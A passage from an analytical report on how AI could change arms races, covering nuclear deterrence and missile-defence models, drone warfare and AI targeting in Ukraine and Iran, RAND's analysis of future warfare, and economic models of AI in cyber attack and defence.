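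Planners also had to guess how many of their weapons would survive an attack. A country that needs 100 surviving warheads wants about 1,000 if it expects 10 per cent to survive, but 5,000 if it prepares for only 2 per cent to survive. In the late 1950s, American analysts forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s, and politicians warned of a "missile gap". In September 1961, US intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the head of its Strategic Air Command had wanted 10,000.

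Rivalry between the armed services also pushed up spending. Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, observe that the US Air Force favoured attacks on military targets while the Navy favoured threatening cities, perhaps because these strategies suited the weapons each service had: bombers and land-based missiles for the Air Force, and submarine missiles for the Navy. Each service thus had a strategy that justified its own weapons, and the country paid for both sets of weapons.

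As extra warheads lost their value, new technology became a more promising way to get ahead. In *Military Technology Races*, Koubi (1999) reports that research and development took less than 1 per cent of the major powers' military spending before the Second World War and 11 to 13 per cent afterwards. Between 1981 and 1987 the US defence budget grew by 38 per cent in real terms, while military research spending doubled from $21 billion to $42 billion. Part of the money went to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles. Koubi argues that a working system could have greatly reduced the value of the Soviet arsenal.

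The research race can therefore be much more decisive than the stockpile race. One more warhead barely changes the balance of power, but a discovery that makes the enemy's warheads useless could overturn it. *Interstate Military Technological Races and Arms Control Agreements* (Koubi, 1998) models such races and finds that countries devote the most resources to a new weapon when they are level, and that both try harder when the follower catches up. This matches the prediction for close rivals in a contest for a fixed prize.

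### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

Missile defence can also undo saturation. If interceptors stop half the warheads that survive a first strike, a country that needed 1,000 warheads now needs 2,000. A defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a surprise attack, so it is most threatening when the country that has it might strike first. As *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains, both superpowers recognized that such defences could upset the balance that deterred each from striking first.

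The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of May 1972 was meant to preserve assured retaliation. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site, and a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site each. The 1972 treaty kept each side open to attack, which made the ratio between arsenals matter less than the ratio between fleets that the Washington treaty had fixed.

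The negotiators also hoped that limits on defence would slow the race in offensive weapons, but it largely continued. The United States had begun to put several separately aimed warheads on each missile, partly to overwhelm Soviet defences, and both countries kept doing so after the treaty removed that reason. Such missiles were also good for attacking silos, and the treaty did not limit counterforce. The Soviet stockpile more than doubled between 1972 and 1986. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

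### Intriligator and Brito's stable and unstable regions

Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito worked out when two nuclear arsenals deter each other. Their 1974 paper models a war in which each side chooses how fast to fire and whether to aim at missiles or cities. If a side attacks both, it fires at missiles first and then switches once to cities.

Without the timing of the war, the model comes down to a simple count. Let M1 and M2 be the two sides' missiles, and let f be the number of enemy missiles that one attacking missile destroys on average. If side 2 fires everything at side 1's missiles, side 1 has

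M1 − f·M2

left to retaliate with, or none if this number is negative. Side 1 deters side 2 if at least D missiles remain, enough to cause unacceptable damage. Side 2 may attack if no more than d remain, where d is the amount of retaliation it would accept. Between d and D lies what *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* calls a grey area, in which a side is not inclined to attack but nothing firmly deters it.

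Two sides with equal arsenals deter each other if each has at least D/(1 − f) missiles. Each may attack the other if both have no more than d/(1 − f). The table uses D = 100 and d = 20.

| Enemy missiles destroyed per missile fired, f | Either side may attack | Both sides deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up to 40 each | from 200 each |
| 0.9 | up to 200 each | from 1,000 each |
| 0.95 | up to 400 each | from 2,000 each |
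| 0.99 | up to 2,000 each | from 10,000 each |
| 1 or more | at any equal number | never |

Intriligator and Brito (1984) conclude in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* that an arms race can lead to peace and a disarming race to war. In their model, at f = 0.9, two countries that build up from 150 missiles each to 1,200 each move from the region of war to the region of mutual deterrence. If they then disarm, they go back through the grey area.

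An unequal build-up is more dangerous. If side 1 has 1,200 missiles, side 2 has 1,000 and f is 0.9, side 1 could destroy all of side 2's missiles. If f were 0.5, side 2 would have 400 left, four times as many as it needs. Safety therefore depends much more on f than on the number of missiles.

The model treats all missiles as equally vulnerable and leaves out accidents, which become more likely as arsenals grow. Other models of the same kind give less support to arms races and suggest that cutting arsenals to moderate levels need not make war more likely.

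### How AI could undo saturation

Submarines and mobile launchers keep f low because they are hard to find and therefore hard to hit. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would remove this protection. Better sensors would find mobile launchers and even the quietest submarines. Millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He argues that a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance.

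Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won a ground war in 100 hours and lost only 31 tanks. This shows that a technological lead can make conventional war extremely decisive. Losing 31 tanks was trivial, but a disarming nuclear strike has to succeed almost completely on the first attempt, because 31 warheads hitting American cities would be a catastrophe.

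OpenAI staff have described a slower but related danger. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology progress ten times as fast. By 2040 the world would then have the sensors it would otherwise have had in 2130, about 50 years after the new American Columbia-class submarines are due to retire. In 2040 the last of the 12 submarines would not yet have gone on its first deployment. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first of these submarines formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, so a navy could hardly redesign its fleet fast enough to keep up.

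*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a lead in AI can weaken deterrence by making military hardware cheaper for one country than for its rivals. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender loses the arms race. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 for only one country, that country can win. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The country leading in AI could then afford radar and laser satellites to detect submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

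The accounts of two rocket companies that Pimpale uses as evidence suggest a smaller saving. Research and overheads make up roughly half to 70 per cent of the companies' spending. If AI reduced both to nothing, costs would fall to between a third and a half of today's level. A tenfold reduction would also require production to become about 70 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale expects savings there too, because production includes engineering work and components whose price mostly reflects research and testing, but this part of the estimate is less certain.

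### The technical replies

Specialists in submarine detection are much more sceptical. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, argues that no algorithm can recover a signal that noise, jamming and decoys have hidden too well. Nuclear submarines are already so quiet that they sometimes collide. New sensors also help the side that is hiding, because Russia and China keep their missile submarines close to home, where they can more easily install and maintain sensors that detect American hunters. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

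Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, comes to a similar conclusion after examining quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez finds that only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improves detection, and that the gains are gradual. This contradicts Pimpale's hopes for satellites. Other engineers disagree with the sceptics, including David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering, who wrote in 2025 that AI is making the ocean transparent and that submarines will no longer move unseen.

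An attacker would have to find every submarine at about the same time. Suppose ten are at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding and sinking each one. If these chances are independent, it destroys all ten only 35 per cent of the time. Even at 99 per cent, at least one submarine survives nearly one time in ten, and one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. But the chances may not be independent. A new sensor that can find one submarine can probably find others of the same design, just as better leadership can help an army in every battle of a war.

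Mobile launchers on land are easier to find than submarines, and AI is already good at searching satellite images. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the former White House official Nikita Lalwani lists cheap responses, such as putting nets over roads and building decoys. If a country has 100 launchers and 900 convincing decoys, an attacker faces 1,000 targets. Decoys also give missiles an advantage over missile defences, because a decoy usually costs much less than an interceptor. Winter-Levy adds that the United States is discussing a missile defence that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

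An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could quickly knock out command systems. But some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that tell their commanders what to do if the country has been destroyed.

These replies are convincing if AI progresses at a moderate pace, but weaker against the scenario of Pruet and colleagues, in which two years bring 20 years' worth of ordinary progress in sensing. Physical limits would still apply, but states would have less time to respond. Winter-Levy accepts that dangerous "windows" could open if AI improves faster than states can adapt. A country could see its rival filling the ocean with sensors, but might not notice that the rival had become much better at analysing data it already collected.

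### Spending without assured retaliation

If the sceptics are right, the cost should be modest. Countries would buy quieter submarines, more decoys and better protection for their command systems, and the survival rate would stay about the same.

If warheads become less likely to survive but some still can, arsenals may grow much larger. In the earlier example, a fall in the survival rate from 10 to 2 per cent makes a country want five times as many warheads. China may already be reacting to a milder version of this problem. It kept perhaps 200 to 300 warheads for decades and had about 600 by 2025. Analysts disagree about the reasons for the increase, but many cite China's fear that American missile defences and precise conventional weapons could defeat a small force.

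Costs may be highest when attack has a moderate advantage. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. When defence is strong, a small arsenal is enough to keep the peace. At an intermediate offensive advantage, states need heavy arms to deter each other. When attack is very strong, war in the model is likely, but smaller, quicker and less costly. This last result is hard to apply to nuclear war, where even a quick attack could kill millions.

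If retaliation became impossible, the theory's predictions would conflict. Under Pimpale's assumptions, the weaker side might have to spend ten dollars to offset each dollar its rival spends. In a highly decisive contest, a cost gap that large should make the weaker side give up. But a country that fears for its survival may value the prize far more than its rival does. If it values the prize ten times as much, the two sides make equal efforts in the ratio form, and the weaker one spends ten times as much money.

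Assured retaliation also keeps the stake small, because a nuclear power can refuse demands that threaten its existence. A disarmed country might have to accept any terms, which could put most of its output at stake. In the guns-and-butter model, a small stake keeps arms spending low no matter how decisive conflict becomes. A technology that ended assured retaliation would both make conflict more decisive and remove this limit on spending.

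Spending could rise before any such technology exists. Pimpale expects countries that merely believe their deterrent is weakening to expand their arsenals and rely more on launching missiles at the first warning of an attack. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode a state's confidence in its ability to retaliate. The missile gap showed how much a mistaken belief can matter. A mistaken belief about AI will be hard to correct because no country can test a disarming strike in advance.

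## Drones and AI targeting in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have tested drones on each other every day for years, whereas nobody can rehearse a disarming nuclear strike. If better sensors and cheap, precise weapons make war more decisive, Ukraine should be one of the first places where the change appears.

### What drones and AI do at the front

The most common attack weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers into its target using video from its camera. Other drones search for targets, drop grenades, carry supplies or fly hundreds of kilometres to hit refineries.

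AI software picks out vehicles and soldiers in drone video, and Ukrainian units share what they find through Delta, a digital map that commanders also use to plan attacks. Many Ukrainian drones have terminal guidance, which lets them fly the last few hundred metres on their own if jamming breaks the link with the pilot. Some interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in the air, use similar software. Human pilots still control most drones for most of the flight.

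Drones cause most of the casualties. *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (ArmyInform, 2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry counted 302,000 Russian soldiers killed or severely wounded by drones between January and late October 2026. *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (Rushton, 2026) attributes 32,739 of September's 46,230 Russian casualties, or about 70 per cent, to drones. In *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, says drones account for 95 per cent of strikes, but many of those strikes hurt nobody. In early 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, credited drones with 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

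These estimates depend heavily on Ukrainian data. The ministry checks each hit on video, but units earn points for verified hits and exchange those points for more drones and other equipment, so they have a reason to claim as many hits as they can.

### Production, prices and hit rates

In July 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and could make 20 million with foreign support. Struck-Feshchenko recalls in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026) that people had doubted his first pledge of 1 million. Long-range drones are a small part of the total. Ukraine made about 300 a day in August and planned to reach 1,000, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026).

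The prices below are rough, and most come from press reports.

| Weapon | Approximate price of one |
|---|---|
| FPV attack drone | $400–500 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | under $2,000 |
| Russian Geran long-range drone | $20,000–50,000 |
| Ukrainian FP-1 long-range drone | $55,000 |
| Patriot interceptor missile | $4 million |

*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) gets the price of interceptor drones from a Ukrainian charity that buys them. Even if only one in three succeeds, destroying a Geran costs less than $6,000, well below the Geran's own price. The offence-defence balance therefore favours the defender against this kind of attack. Ukraine still needs Patriots against ballistic missiles, which are much too fast for interceptor drones.

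Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of FPV drones failed to reach their targets, and that most of those that hit an armoured vehicle did not destroy it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimated in 2025 that terminal guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit, a unit needs 15 drones at a hit rate of 15 per cent but only two at 75 per cent. If guidance added $200 to the price of a $500 drone, the average cost per hit would still fall from about $3,300 to $930.

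### Has combat become more decisive?

Drones have made the outcome more certain for a single vehicle or soldier. The "kill zone", where drones can find and hit almost anything that moves, now extends 20 kilometres from the front. Rushton reports that Russia has largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Newly arrived Russian soldiers survive an average of 20 to 35 minutes on some parts of the front, according to Russian military bloggers cited in CBS News' *Some Russian soldiers last just minutes on front lines against Ukraine's drones* (2026).

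Better drone guidance does not make the whole war more decisive, because the luck of individual drones, like that of individual soldiers in a large battle, already averaged out. If 1,000 drones each have a 15 per cent chance of hitting, the number of hits will nearly always be between 125 and 175. Guidance that raises the hit rate to 75 per cent gives a side five times as many hits from the same number of drones. It therefore works mainly like an increase in effort, and if both sides have it, the ratio of their efforts stays the same.

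The front has moved very little. CSIS estimated that Russia gained about 0.6 per cent of Ukraine's territory in 2024 and 0.8 per cent in 2025, and that its main offensives advanced between 15 and 70 metres a day. But a slow front may reflect a strong defence rather than low decisiveness (m). Suppose an attacker has 60 units of effort, a defender has 40, and the defender's advantage, φ, is 0.8. The attacker wins 27 per cent of the time at m = 1 and 46 per cent at m = 3, so the defender usually holds the line in both cases.

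Drones probably weaken one of the ways numbers decide battles. A commander who gathers troops and vehicles for a breakthrough gives the other side's drones more targets, so armies spread out and attack in small groups. That makes it harder to concentrate soldiers in the way Lanchester had in mind. But drones can still concentrate, because pilots spread over many kilometres can all attack the same target. An advantage in drones could therefore matter more than an advantage in soldiers.

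So far, more drones have not led to a clear rise in casualties. From January to September 2026, Ukraine's monthly count of Russian casualties from drones varied between 26,204 and 33,989 with no clear trend, according to h.ua's *Дрони ЗСУ задепонували або поранили 302 тисячі російських військових* (2026). Yet Powers reports that Ukraine's procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones by early October as in the same period of 2025. Each extra drone may now find fewer exposed soldiers, or Russian countermeasures may have improved at about the same rate as Ukrainian supply. The evidence is weak either way, because the delivery figure compares 2026 with 2025 while the casualty counts cover only 2026.

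### Copying, countermeasures and temporary leads

New weapons lose their advantage quickly. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress in 2024 that GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shells hit their targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used them. Six weeks later, Russian jamming had cut that to 6 per cent.

Jamming of this kind affects every weapon of the same type at once, so firing more of them does not average out its effect. In the simplest case, where strength is the number of shells times their hit rate, an army with 60 units of Excalibur shells would suddenly have the strength of about five. If precise weapons all depend on the same satellite signal or radio link, they can increase the noise in the war as a whole even though they reduce it in each shot.

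Countermeasures that need new hardware can take longer to field than a new radio frequency or software update, which may take only days or weeks. In 2024, Frankenburg Technologies began work on a cheap missile for shooting down drones, and it had moved the missile into production by September 2026, according to Defense Express' *How Fast Can Cheap Interceptor Missile Against Jet-Powered Drones Go*. A lead based on hardware should therefore last longer than one based on code.

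Several temporary leads did affect the fighting:

- **Black Sea, 2022–2024.** Ukraine had almost no navy, but it used explosive drone boats and missiles to push the Russian fleet out of the western Black Sea. Grain ships then returned to Ukrainian ports.
- **Kursk, early 2025.** Russia was first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. They attacked the main supply road to Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region, and by mid-March Ukraine had lost nearly all the territory it held there.
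- **Starlink, February 2026.** SpaceX cut off Russian troops' unauthorized access to its Starlink satellite internet service. Ukraine then retook about 200 square kilometres in five days, according to an analysis by the news agency AFP.

The Black Sea is the best evidence that a lead in drones can be decisive. A warship is large, expensive and hard to hide, and Russia had few to lose. The other two cases are weaker evidence. In Kursk, Russia also had North Korean troops, and the United States had briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. In February 2026, Ukraine retook only 0.03 per cent of the country.

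Fast copying keeps the rivals close, which according to the theory encourages both to keep spending. It may also make total resources more important over a long war. If each technical lead lasted six weeks, a year would contain about nine rounds, and luck would partly even out across them. But the side that adapts better will probably win many of the rounds.

### RAND's four competitions

The case for large numbers of cheap weapons rests on more than the war in Ukraine. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), Zachary Burdette and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, examine how AI could change the competitions between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralized and decentralized command, and cyber offence and cyber defence.

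RAND uses Lanchester's square law to weigh quality against numbers. Germany's Me 262 jet fighter of 1945 was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang. Under the square law, three times as many Mustangs could have matched a force of Me 262s, because three squared is nine. RAND thinks a ninefold advantage is probably about as much as any country could achieve against an advanced opponent.

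ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* illustrates the argument with 300 advanced jets against 950 cheap drones, where each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. The jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000, and the drones' is 950² = 902,500. The drones win with √92,500, or about 304, left. With 850 drones, the jets would win with about 99 left.

The drones' price determines whether they are also the cheaper force. RAND estimates that a J-20, a piloted Chinese fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie. The table applies that ratio to the example and adds Lanchester's linear law.

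| | Square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| Drones needed to match 300 jets | 900 | 2,700 |
| Cost of those drones, compared with the jets | 64% | 191% |

Quantity is therefore the better purchase under the square law but not under the linear law. Tests on land battles have not established the square law, although it may fit air combat better. The price comparison may also favour the drones too much, because the expensive jets could be built without pilots too. If that cut their price by more than 36 per cent, quality would be the better purchase even under the square law.

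RAND expects AI to help armies hide more than it helps them find their enemies. It describes "fog of war machines", software that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and troop movements to confuse the enemy's sensors. RAND's more convincing argument is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have. It also argues that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, but this is weaker support because an army does not need a perfect solution to every case. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) treats cheaper, more precise long-range strikes as a reason for armies to change how they deceive their enemies.

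RAND expects command to remain partly centralized, with senior officers setting goals and local units deciding how to reach them. AI can improve analysis at both levels, but the front line and headquarters will still have different information. In cyber conflict, RAND thinks AI could eventually help defenders by producing software with fewer flaws, though the AI systems would also become targets.

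These predicted changes would have opposite effects on decisiveness. If quantity matters more, the side that can afford more weapons has a larger advantage. If deception works better, the outcome depends more on chance, and a larger budget gives less assurance of victory.

### Why better prediction may not win wars

RAND's comparison of numbers and lethality does little to explain how winning battles leads to winning a war. In *The More Dismal Science* (2024), Lindsay, a political scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that military power "is not a simple production function". AI makes it easier to predict where an enemy unit is or which target matters most. This makes data and human judgement more valuable, because someone still has to decide what to attack and what the war is for. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and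 Iraq and did not win decisively in any of them.

Lindsay uses a model in which two sides bargain over something they could also fight for. The result depends on each side's power to win, the costs of war, what each side demands, and how uncertain they are about these factors, all of which AI can change. For example, AI might make an army stronger, but if the new ability works only while it is secret, the army cannot reveal it to deter an attack. Robots reduce their owner's casualties, but they may also make an enemy doubt the owner's willingness to accept them. AI could also raise the stakes, since Taiwan's chip factories make the island more important to the United States.

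In Ukraine, one of Lindsay's examples, both sides have used drones in a war of attrition, and better information has increased their need for large numbers of weapons instead of replacing them.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 tested AI targeting on a much larger scale. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the US military used the AI model Claude, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than twice the pace of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days.

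The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on the first day, but nearly nine months later Iran, led by Khamenei's son, was still attacking American forces and oil tankers. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes the former American official Steven Feldstein, who thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Former officials told O'Connor that the software had mostly worked as intended.

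The Iran war supports Lindsay's distinction between hitting targets and achieving a political goal. AI may still have had military value, because nobody knows how the campaign would have gone without it. But there is little sign that it made the strikes more precise. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Project Maven, the programme behind the system, made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) says AI sped up targeting but warns that human analysts must know when to question its recommendations.

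Speeding up one stage of an attack may not be enough. Suppose it takes six hours to find a target and four hours to bring a weapon to it. If AI cuts the first stage to six minutes, that stage becomes 60 times as fast, but the whole process becomes only about 2.4 times as fast. Even that gain may not bring victory closer if the enemy can replace its losses.

CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a similar chain from better AI to a specific advantage and then to victory. It predicts that AI will provide some decisive advantages, but that most leads may be too small and short-lived to do so. The size and duration of a lead depend on how fast the leading country improves. Lindsay's argument about political judgement would still apply to a much larger lead, but bottlenecks in logistics or planning might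 not last if AI could do that work too.

### Adoption matters more than invention

Armies can differ greatly in strength even when they have access to the same AI. Kane and Chaudhry argue that military competition depends on how widely an army uses a technology, not on who first fields the most advanced version. In January 2026, the Pentagon ordered its offices to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release, but it missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry say the Pentagon removed barriers to adoption without building enough capacity to train staff and test the systems. Soldiers who do not know how a model fails may trust it too much or stop using it.

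Ukraine's points system is one way to speed up adoption. Units that use drones well get more equipment and can choose what they need, so money moves towards methods that work. Biddle's work on force employment left open whether a government can improve tactics by spending money. Ukraine seems to have done so to some extent, though soldiers fighting for their country's survival have unusually strong reasons to learn.

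If adoption is the main limit, spending more to invent better military AI will add little strength until armies learn to use what they already have. An organizational lead may also last longer than a technical one, since a captured drone is easier to copy than the system that trains its pilots and supplies its parts.

### What cheap weapons do to spending

Cheaper weapons do not necessarily lead to smaller budgets. In the contest for a fixed prize V, identical rivals each spend mV/4 as long as m is no more than 2, whatever a weapon costs. Under the ratio form, the odds of winning depend only on the ratio of the two arsenals, which equals the ratio of spending when both sides pay the same price. If that price halves, each side buys twice as many weapons and spends the same amount. For example, if m is 1 and the prize is worth $100 billion, each side spends $25 billion, which buys 25 million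 drones at $1,000 each or 50 million at $500.

Under the difference form, cheaper weapons can raise spending, because a lower price, like a higher k, can end the peace between unarmed rivals. With V = 100 and k = 0.04, a fall in the price of a weapon from 1 to 0.8 is enough to end it. Budgets would fall only if each side needed a certain number of weapons and had little use for more, as with nuclear warheads that can survive an attack.

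Ukraine and Russia have bought drones in larger quantities. In 2024 Ukraine reported making about 2.2 million drones, while President Vladimir Putin said Russia had made more than 1.5 million. Ukraine has since increased its output more than fourfold and wants to double it again. Powers reports that by October 2026 Ukraine's procurement agency had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. Foreign money pays for part of this. The European Union released €1.2 billion for Ukraine on 7 October, and €15.4 billion of the defence support available for 2026 remained unspent.

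Total military spending has also risen. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) put Ukraine's at $5.9 billion in 2021 and $64.7 billion in 2024, or 34 per cent of its output. Russia's rose over the same period from $65.9 billion to an estimated $149 billion, or 7.1 per cent of output. The invasion caused most of this increase, so these totals cannot show what either country would have spent without drones, but they do show that a large war is still expensive even when drones are cheap.

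One reason is that small drones are still a minor part of military spending. At $500 each, 10 million drones cost $5 billion, less than a tenth of Ukraine's military spending in 2024. Armies still have to pay soldiers and buy shells, vehicles and air defences. Long-range drones could take a larger share. At $55,000 each, 300 a day would cost about $6 billion a year, and 1,000 a day about $20 billion.

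The two budgets also fit the paradox of power better than the naval race did. In 2024 Ukraine spent 43 per cent as much as Russia from an economy about one-eleventh the size. SIPRI calculated that in 2023 Ukraine's own spending plus the military aid it received, which was at least $35 billion, came to 91 per cent of Russia's spending. Ukraine spends a larger share of its output partly because it has more to lose. It is fighting for its existence as a state, while Russia could lose the war and keep nearly all its output.

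## AI in cyber attack and defence

Cyber conflict consists of a very large number of small contests, each between an attacker and a single company, hospital or government office, whereas in Ukraine two armies face each other along one front line.

Attackers can choose their targets, and if they fail against one organization, they can try another. An attacker with a 1 per cent chance against each of 1,000 organizations will get into ten of them on average, and will almost certainly get into at least one. But defenders can copy their protection, which armies cannot do. Everyone who runs a piece of software shares its flaws, but once the company repairs one, it can send the repair to every customer at almost no extra cost.

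### What a lone defender should spend

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked how much a firm should pay to protect its information. Let v be the chance of a breach without extra protection and L the loss it would cause, so the expected loss is vL. Spending z lowers the chance of a breach to S(z), and the firm picks the z that minimizes

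S(z) · L + z

For a broad range of functions S(z), a lone defender's optimal spending never exceeds vL/e, or about 37 per cent of the expected loss vL.

Diminishing returns explain the limit. Suppose a firm's expected loss is $1 million and each extra dollar of protection removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. The firm should stop spending when another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. If each $100,000 removes 24 per cent of the remaining risk, it should spend about $368,000, which leaves an expected loss of about the same amount. If each $100,000 removes 63 per cent, it should spend about $230,000. If each $100,000 removes less than about 10 per cent, it should spend nothing.

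Gordon and Loeb found that a firm should not always spend the most on its most vulnerable information, because some of it may cost too much to protect. Their limit on spending, 37 per cent of the expected loss, does not hold when protection has to be bought all at once. For example, a measure that costs 90 per cent of the expected loss and removes the risk entirely is worth buying.

### When the attacker adapts

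The attacker in Gordon and Loeb's model never reacts to what the defender buys. James Bono's *The Adversarial Discount*, from May 2026, adds an attacker who does. The defender chooses an amount of AI, d, the attacker chooses an amount a, and the chance of a breach on one system is

q = q0·h(a) / [q0·h(a) + (1 − q0)(1 + δ(a)·d·s)]

Here q0 is the chance of a breach when neither side uses AI. The function h(a) starts at 1 and rises as AI strengthens the attack. The function δ(a) measures how well each unit of defensive AI works and falls as the attacker invests. The last term, s, is the defender's capacity to analyse warning signs, which Bono calls signals.

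Defences become less effective because attackers target whatever the defender has installed. Defenders can use AI to search their own systems for flaws before attackers do, but Bono argues that this only reduces the problem because defenders, unlike attackers, have to keep those systems running while they repair them.

For a made-up example, let q0 be 10 per cent, s = 1, h(a) = √(1 + a) and δ(a) = 1/(1 + a/2).

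| Situation | Attacker's AI, a | Defender's AI, d | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side uses AI | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |
| Only the defender does | 0 | 3 | 2.7% |
| Only the attacker does | 3 | 0 | 18.2% |
| Both do, but defences keep their full effect | 3 | 3 | 5.3% |
| Both do, and the attacker erodes defences | 3 | 3 | 9.2% |

Erosion therefore cancels most of what the defender gained. Bono's arms race ratio, R, compares the effect of one more unit of AI on each side:

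R = h′(a)(1 + δ(a)·d·s) / (h(a)·δ(a)·s) + |δ′(a)|·d/δ(a)

The first part is the attacker's gain from stronger attacks, and the second is its gain from eroding defences. In the example, R starts at 0.5, so the defender's first unit has twice the effect of the attacker's. With 3 units on each side, R is 1.29, so the attacker's next unit has more effect than the defender's. The defender's spending raises R because it gives the attacker more to erode. If the attacker had 3 units and the defender none, R would be only 0.31.

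Suppose a unit of AI costs each side 1, and a breach costs the defender 66 and is worth 51 to the attacker. There is then an equilibrium in which each side buys three units. The chance of a breach is slightly lower than if neither side had AI, but both sides are worse off. The defender's spending and expected losses together rise from 6.6 to 9.1, and the attacker's expected gain falls from 5.1 to 1.7. Against an attacker without AI, the same defender would buy only about 1.6 units.

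Bono also proves that spending in the arms race settles at a steady level from any starting point if there is only one equilibrium and each side keeps moving towards its best reply. A defender who invests late suffers more breaches along the way but reaches the same level of spending.

The proof that there is only one equilibrium has a gap, because it assumes the attacker anticipates how the defender will respond, while in a Nash equilibrium each side takes the other's spending as given. In the example, an attacker who anticipated the response would buy about 0.2 units instead of 3, to avoid provoking more defence. The example has only one equilibrium, but the proof does not establish this in general.

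### Sharing signals across systems

A large organization has many systems to protect, and its analysts have limited time. If it has N systems, each gets only 1/N of their attention. A warning on one system may help protect the others, however. Bono measures this sharing by γ, which is 0 if warnings never help elsewhere and 1 if they help everywhere equally. The arms race ratio at the start, before either side invests, is

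R0 = αN / [δ0·s·(1 + γ(N − 1))]

where α is the effect of the attacker's first unit of AI on h, and δ0 is the value of δ before any erosion. At γ = 1, N cancels out. The table continues the example, in which α = 0.5 and δ0 = 1. Its last two columns assume 3 units of AI on each side.

| Systems | R0, no sharing | R0, γ = 0.5 | R0, full sharing | Chance of at least one breach, no sharing | Chance of at least one breach, full sharing |
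|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.5 | 84% | 62% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.5 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Even partial sharing removes most of the advantage that more targets give the attacker in the ratio. The overall chance of a breach still rises with the number of systems, N, because each system is another place where something can go wrong.

The formula assumes that the capacity to analyse warnings stays fixed as the number of systems grows. This is reasonable for human analysts, but software can often monitor another system at little extra cost. AI might therefore help large defenders give each system more attention, even if it made no single defence stronger.

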